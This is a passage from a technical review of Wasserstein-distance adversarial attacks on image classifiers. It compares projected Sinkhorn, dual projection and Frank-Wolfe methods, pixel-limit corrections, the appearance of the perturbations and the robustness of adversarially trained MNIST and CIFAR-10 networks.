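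Because the iteration is approximate, Hu's group also had to set error tolerances. In an attack, the algorithm stops only when the plan's transport cost is no more than 1% over budget and the new image's total brightness is within 1% of the original's. For an average digit, 1% of the total brightness is about one white pixel. For adversarial training, the group loosened both tolerances to 10% to save time, since a training image can be useful even if it slightly violates the constraints.

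### Correcting the plan after the attack

Wu and colleagues deal with the upper limit only once, at the end. Their attacks search over transport plans and ignore the limit while they run. A final projection then replaces the finished plan $G$ with the nearest one that produces a valid image:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0}\ \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j}(\Pi_{ij}-G_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij}=x_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} \le 1, \quad \sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta .$$

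This is the dual projection problem with the middle constraint added. That constraint caps every pixel at 1, and Wu's group calls the resulting problem a capacity-constrained projection.

The solution has the same form as before, with an extra charge $\mu_j \ge 0$ for delivering mass to pixel $j$:

$$\Pi_{ij} = \max(G_{ij} - \psi C_{ij} - \mu_j - \tau_i,\ 0).$$

The method alternates between updating the transport multiplier $\psi$ and the multipliers that keep each pixel at or below 1. With the pixel multipliers fixed, it finds $\psi$ by bisection. With $\psi$ fixed, it takes 10 or 20 steps of accelerated gradient ascent on the pixel multipliers. The gradient for pixel $j$ is the mass it receives minus 1, so its multiplier rises when the pixel receives more than 1, which sends some of the mass elsewhere, and falls towards zero when it receives less.

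After a few hundred rounds, the pixel values meet the limit to about three decimal places. An ordinary dual projection takes only about 15 bisection cycles, so running the longer method at every PGD step would be very slow.

Wu's group measured the distances and checked the pixel values of 100 attacked MNIST digits at a budget of 0.5, with and without the correction. The distances in the table are averages, but the last two columns give values for the worst image in the batch.

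| Attack | Average distance | Largest pixel value | Mass above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 0.110 | 1.47 | 3.6% |
| Dual projection, uncorrected | 0.493 | 4.12 | 15.8% |
| Dual projection, corrected | 0.445 | 1.00003 | 0.00003% |
| Frank-Wolfe, uncorrected | 0.428 | 3.96 | 10.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe, corrected | 0.399 | 1.00002 | 0.00003% |

Every image was within the Wasserstein budget, but without correction the two stronger attacks produced pixels about four times as bright as white. Following the gradient naturally causes such pile-ups. If brightening one pixel raises the loss more than brightening any of its neighbours, the attack can raise the loss by moving mass there from all the nearby pixels, and a 5 by 5 window lets up to 25 pixels contribute. The problem is worse on MNIST because many pixels in its strokes are already white, so any mass moved into them exceeds the limit.

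The correction reduced the average distance by 10% for dual projection and 7% for Frank-Wolfe. It also weakens the attacks, because the nearest valid plan isn't necessarily the most damaging one. Against one adversarially trained MNIST model, the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack became less effective as its budget grew. Hu's method avoids this problem by enforcing the limit at every step, but it keeps the entropy term that makes projected Sinkhorn inexact.

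Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to keep projected Sinkhorn within the pixel limit, so they let it exceed the limit in their comparisons, which favours the older attack. They believed no earlier work on Wasserstein attacks had dealt with the limit, but Hu and colleagues had presented their solution at an ICLR workshop earlier in 2020.

### Letting mass appear and disappear

Subramanyam instead drops the equal-mass condition, arguing that images don't naturally have equal total brightness and that normalising them throws information away. The attack uses unbalanced optimal transport. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (2022) explains that this method replaces the strict requirement with a penalty.

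Apart from a small entropy term, Subramanyam's plan minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}C_{ij} + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi\mathbf{1}\,\|\,x) + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(\Pi^\top\mathbf{1}\,\|\,z), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(a\|b) = \sum_i \Big(a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i} - a_i + b_i\Big).$$

The first KL term compares the mass leaving each pixel with that pixel's mass in the original image, and the second compares the mass arriving at each pixel with its mass in the new image. Each term is zero when the amounts match. A larger weight $\rho$ penalizes mismatches more, and a very large $\rho$ restores the equal-mass rule.

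Subramanyam uses $\rho = 0.01$, which puts a very small penalty on changes in brightness. Under the best plan for a single pixel, changing its value from $a$ to $b$ without moving any mass has a cost of $\rho(\sqrt{a}-\sqrt{b})^2$. Turning a white pixel black, or a black pixel white, therefore has a cost of 0.01. If the cost matrix measures distance in pixels, moving the same mass to the next pixel has a cost of 1, fifty times the cost of destroying it and creating it again there.

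The attack's budget doesn't cover these penalties. Subramanyam scales the plan to a total of 1 and requires its transport cost to be at most 0.2, so the budget limits only the average distance travelled by the mass in the plan. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes how an unbalanced problem with KL penalties separates into finding a single number for how much mass to transport and solving an ordinary transport problem for how to arrange it. Subramanyam's budget applies only to the arrangement. Dimming a whole image still uses none of the budget, because a plan that leaves all the mass in place has a transport cost of zero.

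The published formulas are also inconsistent about whether the projection adds or removes brightness. Setting the paper's derivative for the new image to zero means subtracting a correction from every pixel of the stepped image, which darkens it, but the algorithm adds the correction. With the paper's settings, this adds 0.02 to each pixel when the multiplier $\beta$ is zero. Over 784 pixels, that is about 16 units of extra mass, or roughly a sixth of the mass of an average digit. The formulas include no upper limit on pixel values.

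The cost matrix also differs, as it covers the whole image and uses city-block distance, while the attacks by Wong's and Hu's groups use a local window. Subramanyam compared MNIST digits with rotated copies, after aligning the two, and calculated the distance under all three definitions. For a rotation of 10 degrees, the new definition gave 0.060, compared with 0.015 for Wong's and 0.011 for Hu's. For 30 degrees, the values were much closer, at 0.144, 0.137 and 0.118. No fixed factor therefore converts a budget of 0.2 in this attack into a budget for the others.

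## Why the perturbations look different

L-infinity, L2 and Wasserstein attacks leave visibly different marks on a handwritten digit. Some of the difference follows from the threat models, and some probably comes from the approximate projection in the 2019 attack, although the 2019 paper attributed that part to the Wasserstein distance.

### Three attacks on a digit

Wong and colleagues show the same MNIST digit under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.3 and a Wasserstein attack with a budget of 0.4. The L-infinity attack changes both the digit and the black background, while the Wasserstein attack changes pixels on and near the strokes. Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison that includes an L2 attack, which also tends to alter the background.

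A linear approximation explains most of the difference. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel $i$, a small perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. The perturbation that makes this sum largest depends on which distance the attack limits.

Under an L-infinity limit, the best perturbation is $\delta_i = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The attacker uses the full budget $\epsilon$ on every pixel that affects the loss, however small its effect. Black background pixels can't get darker, so the attack brightens those with a positive derivative and leaves the rest black.

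Under an L2 limit, the best perturbation is $\delta_i = \epsilon\, g_i / \|g\|_2$. Each pixel changes in proportion to its effect on the loss. A background pixel therefore changes as much as a stroke pixel with the same derivative, as long as both stay within the valid pixel range.

In a Wasserstein attack, moving $m$ units from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$ raises the loss by about $m(g_j - g_i)$ and uses $mC_{ij}$ of the transport budget. The best moves are those with the largest value of

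$$\frac{g_j - g_i}{C_{ij}},$$

as long as pixel $i$ has mass to move. On a digit, that mass is in the strokes. For a black pixel ten steps from a stroke to be as good a destination as one right beside it, the difference in derivatives has to be ten times as large.

The 5 by 5 window in both groups' attacks also keeps the changes close to the strokes. The Wasserstein limit alone would allow distant changes, although they use more of the budget. Moving one white pixel's mass ten pixels into the background of an average digit would use about 0.1 of the 0.4 budget in Wong's example, but the window prevents it. The published images therefore don't show how local the changes would be without a window.

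### Outlines and the entropy term

Wong and colleagues also saw a pattern in the changes near the strokes, writing that the Wasserstein perturbation "has a structure reflecting the actual content of the image". They reported the same for CIFAR-10 photographs from all ten classes, and considered this a step towards a more natural kind of adversarial attack.

Wu and colleagues argue that the shapes come from heavy entropic regularisation, which favours transport plans in which each pixel spreads its mass evenly over nearby pixels. Where neighbouring pixels are equally bright, each one gains about as much mass as it loses, so the image barely changes. At an edge, there is a net flow of mass from the bright side to the dark side, so the perturbation traces the edges.

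The six-pixel row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) shows how this works. Suppose every pixel sends a third of its mass to each neighbour. The second pixel gives away two thirds of a unit and gets two thirds back. The third pixel also gives away two thirds but gets only one third back, because its right-hand neighbour is black. The perturbation is

$$(0,\ 0,\ -\tfrac13,\ +\tfrac13,\ 0,\ 0),$$

which marks the edge and nothing else. The plan moves 5/3 of the row's 3 units by one pixel, at a transport cost of 0.56, but the new row is only 0.11 from the original in Wasserstein distance. The other 80% of the cost pays for exchanges that cancel out.

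The outline is the difference between the image and a slightly blurred copy. This calculation doesn't involve a classifier, so the outline would look the same whichever network was under attack. The calculation also fits the side experiments by Wong's group, in which stronger regularisation blurred the images.

To test their explanation, Wu's group compared perturbations from several attacks, with budgets of 0.2 on MNIST, 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on ImageNet. Dual projection, which has no entropy term, produced very sparse perturbations that didn't reflect the shapes in the images. So did Frank-Wolfe with its usual small entropy weight, $\gamma = 0.001$. When the researchers gradually raised the weight in Frank-Wolfe, the outlines came back, and they were present in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 examples at $\gamma = 10$.

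The size of that increase explains why the outlines returned. Frank-Wolfe divides a pixel's mass in proportion to $e^{-(H_{ij}+\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}$, with entries of $H$ between −1 and 1. With $\gamma = 10$, the best destination at a given distance receives at most $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, times as much mass as the worst, so the gradient hardly affects where the mass goes. With $\gamma = 0.001$, a difference of only 0.01 in $H$ between two equally distant destinations gives one about 22,000 times as much mass as the other.

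The same formula helps explain why the perturbations are sparse. When $\gamma$ is tiny, nearly all of a pixel's mass stays where it is unless $g_j - g_i > \psi C_{ij}$ for some destination $j$. A small budget requires a large $\psi$, so few pixels meet this condition.

The Frank-Wolfe comparison is the best evidence for the entropic explanation because it changes only the entropy weight. The projected Sinkhorn images are less conclusive. Wu's group made them with steps of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations to show the approximation error clearly, whereas the 2019 attack used steps of 0.1 and at most 400 iterations. When Wu's group used steps of 0.1, the perturbations were often blurry and didn't necessarily show clear shapes, though they were still much denser than those from the more exact attacks. The group suggests that different normalisation may explain why its images don't quite match those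 from 2019. Both groups judged the shapes by eye from a few examples, and neither reports a measure of how closely the perturbations follow edges.

Wu's results show that a Wasserstein perturbation need not outline the object, but they don't affect the argument about distance. On a digit, even a sparse perturbation has to move mass from the strokes to nearby pixels, which leaves the distant background black. This constraint matters much less for photographs, where nearly every pixel has mass and rearranging a patch of sky takes no more transport than rearranging the edge of an animal. The entropy term therefore probably contributes even more to the outlines that Wong's group saw on CIFAR-10 than to those on MNIST.

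### Perturbing a decoder instead of pixels

Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, compared L2 and Wasserstein distance using a different kind of attack. They used a decoder, a network whose layers turn a list of numbers into an image of a digit. The attack changes the features at an intermediate layer, and the remaining layers turn the changed features into an image.

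Čermák and Adam start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, then bring it as close as possible to the original digit while keeping it misclassified, rather than raising the loss inside a ball of fixed size. They ran this attack once with L2 distance and once with an entropy-regularised approximation of the Wasserstein distance.

They judged that the Wasserstein version left fewer grey artefacts around the digits, and they attribute this to its taking pixel positions into account. A rough calculation supports that explanation. Raising 100 background pixels to 0.05 creates a faint grey haze with an L2 size of about 0.5, while moving one white pixel's mass to a black neighbour has an L2 size of 1.41, so the haze is the smaller change under L2. The single move is smaller under Wasserstein distance, at 0.01 on an average digit compared with about 0.25 for the haze, if the haze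 comes from strokes five pixels away on average.

The study also measured both distances for a pixel-based L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner. The table gives averages for attacks in which any wrong label counted as success, on a standard network and on the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group.

| Attack | Standard, L2 | Standard, Wasserstein | Adversarially trained, L2 | Adversarially trained, Wasserstein |
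|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, minimising L2 | 7.85 | 1.77 | 17.36 | 0.78 |
| Decoder, minimising L2 | 15.28 | 1.49 | 22.78 | 2.48 |
| Decoder, minimising Wasserstein | 20.87 | 0.08 | 24.68 | 0.19 |

On the standard network, switching the decoder attack from L2 to Wasserstein distance raised the average L2 distance by 37% but reduced the Wasserstein distance by about 95%. These values shouldn't be compared with budgets from other papers. One L2 average in the study is 29.75, but two 28 by 28 images with values from 0 to 1 can differ by at most 28 in L2 distance, so the study must have used a different scale or image size.

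The results provide little evidence on whether Wasserstein perturbations naturally follow edges. Čermák and Adam found changes concentrated around the edges of the digit in both versions of their attack, so the decoder is a more likely cause than the distance. They also normalised each image before measuring the Wasserstein distance, which lets the attack change overall brightness without adding to the measured distance. The decoder generated all the original digits, because the method can't attack an image the decoder can't produce.

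The attacked network also affects the pattern. On the standard network, the pixel-based L2 attack spread its changes almost uniformly over the image. On the adversarially trained network, the changes shifted towards the edges of the digit. The average L2 distance more than doubled, but the Wasserstein distance fell by more than half, as expected if the changes moved less brightness over long distances. The changes made by an L2 attack can therefore also follow the content of an image if the network responds mainly to the digit's strokes.

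### Whether people can see the changes

Wasserstein attacks are meant to produce changes that people are unlikely to notice, but the main papers on them assume this without testing it. Levine and Feizi call it an intuition that moving brightness a short distance is less perceptible than moving it a long way. Hu and colleagues write that earlier work had proposed the Wasserstein distance as "a more perceptually-aligned metric", citing a 1989 paper. Neither paper reports an experiment with people, nor do those by Wong's and Wu's groups.

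Even a small budget can allow a visible change, since 0.01 is enough to turn a black pixel of an average digit white. The more exact attacks may be easier to notice than the 2019 attack, because they change a few pixels a lot instead of blurring many. In the CIFAR-10 examples from Wong's group, the largest change to a single pixel, summed over its three colour channels, was 0.165, or about 42 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. An L-infinity budget of 8 levels per channel allows a total of at most 24.

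One experiment with people did include the Wasserstein distance, under the name earth mover's distance. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked participants to strengthen a change to a photograph step by step until they just noticed it. The photographs were of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each with ten kinds of change. The analysis covered the 42 of 68 participants who passed attention checks. If a distance matched human perception, all the versions of a photograph with just-noticeable changes would be the same distance from the original.

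*Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, a later paper on the experiment, reports the ratio of the largest to the smallest just-noticeable distance for each photograph. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1, but the ratio was about 14 for L-infinity, 90 to 143 for L2, and 43,000 to 68,000 for the earth mover's distance. Some of the changes affected only one colour value in one pixel, which helps explain the extreme ratios.

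This result doesn't settle whether Wasserstein attacks are visible. None of the ten changes came from a Wasserstein attack, and the researchers calculated a different distance. Their formula treats each image as a histogram and measures distance along a single line, so it doesn't capture how far brightness moves across a two-dimensional image.

There is better evidence for a related attack that moves pixels. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), 93 people saw an original photograph and its attacked version side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked version in 47% of 2,740 judgements, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The attack has no Wasserstein limit, so the result may not apply to Wasserstein attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared how visible people found several attacks, including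 this one, L-infinity and L2 attacks, and attacks based on JPEG compression and colour changes, but it did not include a Wasserstein attack.

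## Accuracy of MNIST models under attack

A Wasserstein attack's success rate is easier to measure than the visibility of its changes. In 2019, adversarial training seemed to protect an MNIST network well. In 2020, stronger attacks cut that network's accuracy to about 1%, far below that of an undefended network under the same attacks.

These measurements date from 2019 to about 2021, and there appear to be no re-tests from 2025 or 2026. Recent papers with similar titles, such as *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), study distributional robustness instead.

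### Four versions of a small network

Wong and colleagues attacked four versions of a small convolutional network, which had two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and a fully connected layer of 100 units.

| Version | Accuracy on clean digits |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.90% |
| Binarised input | 98.73% |
| Provably robust to L-infinity changes up to 0.1 | 98.20% |
| Adversarial training on the 2019 Wasserstein attack | 96.95% |

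The Wasserstein attack fooled the standard network on 50% of digits at a budget of 0.5 and on 94% at a budget of 1.0. Shifting a whole digit by one pixel requires a budget of 1.0.

Binarisation makes every pixel fully black or fully white, usually by rounding, before the image enters the network. It works well against L-infinity attacks on MNIST because most pixels are already close to black or white. With an L-infinity budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, and rounding turns it black again. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports an error rate of at most 11.4% for a binarised network under a repeated L-infinity attack, about as good as the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), binarisation raised a standard network's adversarial accuracy from 0% to 74.64% without adversarial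 training.

Wong and colleagues found that binarisation was only marginally better than no defence against the Wasserstein attack. This is because moving slightly more than half a unit of mass from a white pixel to a black neighbour makes both pixels round the other way. On an average digit, each such move adds about 0.005 to the Wasserstein distance, so a budget of 0.5 allows about 100 of them. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had already reported a similar weakness, that rotating a digit by 20 degrees before running the L-infinity attack was enough to evade both the binarised network and the one from Mądry's group.

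Even the marginal gain may be an artefact of the attack. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based attack has to use an approximate gradient instead, and a poor approximation makes a network look more robust than it is.

The attack needed a much larger budget to reach the same success rate against the L-infinity-robust network as against the standard and binarised ones, though it eventually reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The network's robustness proof doesn't cover Wasserstein changes, so the protection may depend on the attack. Projected Sinkhorn spreads mass thinly over many pixels, which produces the kind of small per-pixel change that L-infinity training covers.

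The adversarially trained network did best and was the only one of the four that the attack couldn't reduce to 0% accuracy. Hu and colleagues later ran the 2019 attack on this network, which still classified 71% of digits correctly at a budget of 1.28.

Wong and colleagues trained this network on budgets from 0.1 to 2.1 to avoid what they call a robustness cliff, where a network trained for a single budget can fail abruptly against a slightly larger one. For example, the L-infinity network from Mądry's group scored 89.3% at its training budget of 0.3, but *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* gives its accuracy at 0.35 as 34.88%. Training on a range of budgets helps with this problem, but it does not protect the network against better attack methods.

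### Stronger attacks on the standard network

Wu and colleagues attacked the standard network again in 2020. The table gives its accuracy in percent at five budgets. "Uncorrected" means pixels could be brighter than white.

| Attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 1000$ | 96.5 | 91.2 | 78.0 | 59.1 | 40.1 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, $\lambda = 1500$ | 95.2 | 82.3 | 58.2 | failed | failed |
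| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 16.9 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Dual projection | 63.4 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dual projection, uncorrected | 42.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two attacks already differ greatly at a budget of 0.1, which is enough to move about ten white pixels of an average digit by one step. Projected Sinkhorn fooled the network on hardly any digits beyond those it already got wrong, while dual projection fooled it on about a third. The 2019 test started at a budget of 0.3, so it couldn't have shown this weakness in projected Sinkhorn.

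The older attack is stronger with weaker regularisation. Raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 1,500 cut accuracy at 0.3 from 78.0% to 58.2%, but the calculation failed numerically at 0.4 and above. Correcting for over-bright pixels raised accuracy under dual projection by 21 percentage points at 0.1, so more than a third of the uncorrected attack's successes depended on exceeding the pixel limit.

Projected Sinkhorn reduced accuracy to 40.1% at a budget of 0.5 in the test by Wu's group, compared with 50% in the 2019 test. The difference is probably due to the test procedure. The 2019 attack increased its budget as it ran and had completed only 60 iterations when the budget passed 0.5. Wu's group ran the attack separately at each budget and also let projected Sinkhorn exceed the pixel limit.

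Hu and colleagues measured the average budget needed to fool a standard MNIST network. Their attack lowered it from 0.443, the figure for the 2019 projected Sinkhorn attack, to 0.135. Interpolating in the table above gives similar median budgets, with the network's accuracy falling to half at about 0.45 under projected Sinkhorn and 0.13 under dual projection. Two groups using different algorithms therefore found that the 2019 attack overstated the necessary budget by a factor of more than three. On an average digit, the larger budget is enough to move about 45 white pixels by one step, and the smaller one about 14.

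### The collapse of the adversarially trained network

Both groups also attacked the released copy of the network that Wong's group adversarially trained, which classifies 97.28% of clean digits correctly. The table shows accuracies in percent, with Hu and colleagues' budgets divided by 784 to put them on the same scale. The last column is for Hu and colleagues' attack, which takes larger steps along the gradient but still projects with a version of projected Sinkhorn.

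| Budget | 2019 attack | Dual projection | Larger steps along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | | | 90 |
| 0.026 | | | 85 |
| 0.064 | | | 68 |
| 0.1 | 95.0 | 1.1 | |
| 0.128 | 94 | | 39 |
| 0.2 | 92.4 | 0.8 | |
| 0.255 | 91 | | 8 |
| 0.5 | 86.5 | 0.6 | |
| 0.638 | 83 | | 1 |
| 1.276 | 71 | | 1 |

Hu's group reports 100% accuracy under the 2019 attack for budgets of 0.064 and below. That is higher than the network's accuracy on clean digits, so the search presumably began at a larger budget, and the table leaves those entries blank.

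Under the 2019 attack, the adversarially trained network looked robust: the two groups' results form a smooth decline in accuracy from 95.0% to 71% as the budget grows. Under dual projection, however, adversarial training made the network much easier to fool. At a budget of 0.1, its accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the standard network.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the network overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, learning to resist the images this attack produces but not other images in the same Wasserstein ball. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and compare the effect to "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained on one-step attacks loses its resistance to multi-step attacks.

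The last two columns support this diagnosis. On a standard network, the two newer attacks are about equally strong. On the adversarially trained network, the attack by Hu's group left 39% accuracy at a budget of 0.128, while dual projection left only 1.1% at a smaller budget. This is probably because the network was trained on images from projected Sinkhorn, which made it somewhat resistant to any attack that uses that method. Dual projection has no entropy term, and its sparse changes look nothing like those in the training images.

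Overfitting explains the lack of protection but not the harm. The harm may occur because a network trained on smeared digits has to respond more strongly to small differences between neighbouring pixels, which a sparse attack can exploit, but neither group tested this.

With Frank-Wolfe on the same network, accuracy after the pixel correction rose with the attacker's budget, from 4.8% at 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Real robustness can't increase with the budget, because every image within a budget of 0.1 is also within a budget of 0.5. Without the correction, accuracy fell steadily from 0.8% to 0.0%. A larger budget leaves more over-bright pixels to correct, and the correction can undo the attack. An evaluator who kept the successful adversarial images from the 0.1 budget would report at most 4.8% at every larger budget.

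Projected Sinkhorn with $\lambda = 1500$ had a similar problem, although it used no such correction. Accuracy fell to 82.7% at a budget of 0.3, then rose to 90.5% at 0.5. This setting had failed numerically on the standard network at budgets of 0.4 and above, so numerical failure probably caused the rise here too.

### Training on the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues then trained a network on 40-iteration Frank-Wolfe attacks with a fixed budget of 0.3, choosing Frank-Wolfe because it is fast. The table compares the three networks under dual projection, again in percent.

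| Training | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.89 | 63.4 | 13.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| On the 2019 attack | 97.28 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| On Frank-Wolfe | 95.83 | 92.6 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 70.7 | 59.7 |

The new network resists attacks well beyond its training budget, and its accuracy doesn't drop sharply just above 0.3. At a budget of 0.5, it scored 59.7% under dual projection, 66.8% under Frank-Wolfe and 90.5% under projected Sinkhorn. It had never trained on dual projection, so its resistance isn't limited to adversarial images from a single algorithm. But Frank-Wolfe and dual projection search the same transport plans and both make sparse changes, so this is a milder test than the one the 2019 network failed.

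The protection lowers accuracy on clean images. Of the 10,000 clean test digits, the standard network misclassifies about 111 and the Frank-Wolfe-trained network about 417. Training collapsed when Wu's group tried larger budgets of 0.4 and 0.5. The 2019 training had gone up to 2.1 without collapsing, presumably because its attack used so little of the nominal budget.

Hu and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs against their own attack, with budgets growing exponentially from 0.1 to 10. It classified 92.8% of clean digits correctly. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 81% at a budget of 0.128, 67% at 0.255, 41% at 0.51 and 14% at 1.02. Wu's network appears more accurate on both clean and attacked digits, although the two groups used different attacks. Nobody appears to have tested Hu's network with dual projection, and the 2019 case suggests that its accuracy could be much lower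 under that attack.

At large budgets, Hu's network did worse than the 2019 network under the 2019 attack. Hu's group suspects that the older network's lead there is a sign of overfitting. Using larger networks didn't close the gap.

All these accuracies are upper bounds. The attacks on Wu's network ignored the pixel limit until a correction at the end, and a search that respected it throughout might fool the network more often. Without the correction, dual projection left 44.6% accuracy at 0.5, but some of those images are invalid, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

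Re-testing also matters for comparisons between defences. Levine and Feizi report that their smoothing defence was more accurate on MNIST than all existing practical defences at small budgets, but they measured this with the 2019 attack.

### Transfer between threat models

The groups that built the stronger attacks in 2020 didn't report results for the binarised or L-infinity-robust networks. Subramanyam later ran Hu's attack on an L-infinity-robust MNIST network with the same clean accuracy, 98.2%, as the one from 2019, but reported the results only as curves. The standard network's accuracy fell to about 0% within a budget of 0.5. The L-infinity-robust network was less accurate than one that Subramanyam had trained, and the gap widened as the budget grew. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection that L-infinity training gave against the 2019 Wasserstein attack remains against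 stronger ones. No one appears to have tested the binarised network with a stronger Wasserstein attack, but its lead over the standard network was already small under the 2019 attack.

Training against Wasserstein attacks gave almost no protection from L-infinity attacks. Subramanyam ran several norm-based attacks with budgets of up to 0.3. Under a multi-step L-infinity attack with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, the networks from Wong's and Hu's groups had accuracies of 0.00% and 0.7%. The L-infinity-robust network's accuracy was 0.02%, but its robustness is guaranteed only for budgets of up to 0.1.

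In an apparent exception from the same comparison, Wong's network kept 94.49% accuracy under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, while the standard network kept 6.2%. The high score is more likely due to too few iterations than to real resistance, because the attack keeps enlarging its changes until it succeeds if it runs long enough.

Subramanyam's network scored 98.01% on clean digits and 90.24% under the momentum attack. It was trained on the unbalanced attack, which can brighten or darken a pixel without moving mass from elsewhere. Training on such changes is closer to training under a norm limit, which probably explains the difference. The unbalanced attack reduced the accuracy of Wong's network to 0.0%, Hu's to 4.66% and the standard network's to 1.7%, but its budget isn't comparable with those of the other attacks.

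### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2019, Wong and colleagues used a Wasserstein attack to fool a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet18 on 25% of images at a budget of 0.01 and 97% at 0.1. At 0.1, a smaller network with provable L-infinity robustness up to 2/255 kept 61% accuracy, down from 66% on clean images. A network adversarially trained on the Wasserstein attack kept 76%, down from 81%.

Wu and colleagues tested much smaller budgets. The table gives accuracy in percent under projected Sinkhorn ($\lambda = 3000$ for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for ImageNet) and dual projection.

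| Network | Clean | Sinkhorn, 0.001 | Dual, 0.001 | Sinkhorn, 0.005 | Dual, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 94.76 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 85.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on the 2019 attack | 81.68 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Frank-Wolfe | 82.57 | 82.4 | 76.8 | 81.8 | 56.8 |
| ImageNet, standard | 72.0 | 68.0 | 9.0 | 52.4 | 7.0 |

The ImageNet row covers only the first 100 validation images, so small differences in it mean little. On CIFAR-10, unlike on MNIST, training on the 2019 attack gave real protection at these budgets, with accuracy of 42.2% against 3.4% for the standard network. The CIFAR-10 test was also easier, because the network had trained on budgets from 0.01 to 0.38, all larger than the ones in the table, while the MNIST network's training budgets started at the smallest one tested.

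This protection doesn't last at larger budgets. The attack by Hu and colleagues reduced the same CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20% at a listed budget of 100, 9% at 200 and 0% at 1,000. These budgets need careful conversion because they are multiplied by a pixel count that could be 1,024 or 3,072, and Hu's definition scales each colour channel separately. Under any of these interpretations, the 76% accuracy that Wong's group reported at a budget of 0.1 falls to 20% or lower. The 2019 attack left 77% accuracy at a listed budget of 1,000. If that budget matches Wong's 0.1, Hu's attack reduces accuracy there to 0%.

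Hu's own CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 52% at a listed budget of 100 and 43% at budgets from 200 to 1,600. An attacker with eight times the budget should fool more images, so the constant accuracy suggests that the search got stuck rather than that 43% of the images are safe.

### Shifts, rotations and blur

The Wasserstein threat model was meant to treat small movements as small changes, so one might expect training against it to help with ordinary shifts and rotations. Hu and colleagues compared a standard network with their Wasserstein-trained network on test images altered by fixed changes, without searching for the worst one. Entries are accuracies in percent.

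| Change | MNIST, standard | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Translation, 5% | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation, 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
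| Blur, width 3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, width 5 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, width 7 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

On MNIST, training lowered accuracy under every change except the largest translation, where it raised accuracy by a negligible one point. Hu's group says training helped only against blur on CIFAR-10, where it raised accuracy from 35.1% to 69.5% at the smallest width. But their figures also show a smaller gain under a 20-degree rotation, where the trained network was six points more accurate despite being ten points less accurate on clean images.

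The entropy term in projected Sinkhorn blurs the training images, but it may not explain the gain under blur. Hu's group used the same kind of projection on MNIST, where the narrowest blur lowered the trained network's accuracy by about five points and the standard network's by almost nothing.

Subramanyam repeated the translation and rotation tests on MNIST and also found no useful gain. Under a 20% translation, accuracy was 47.85% for the standard network, 45.83% for Wong's, 50.02% for Hu's and 42.8% for Subramanyam's. Under the largest rotation, 30 degrees, the standard network was the most accurate of the four, at 93.67%. The angles in the two studies may not be comparable, because the standard network's accuracy at 20 degrees was 97.39% in this test and 91.9% in Hu's.

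This is partly because the networks withstand only attacks with small budgets. Shifting a digit by 5% of the image's width produces a Wasserstein distance of about 1.0, and Hu and colleagues' MNIST network was only 14% accurate under an attack of that size. They expect a defence that works at larger budgets to help with natural changes too.

They also suggest narrowing the threat model to smooth movements, by limiting how much the movement varies across the image:

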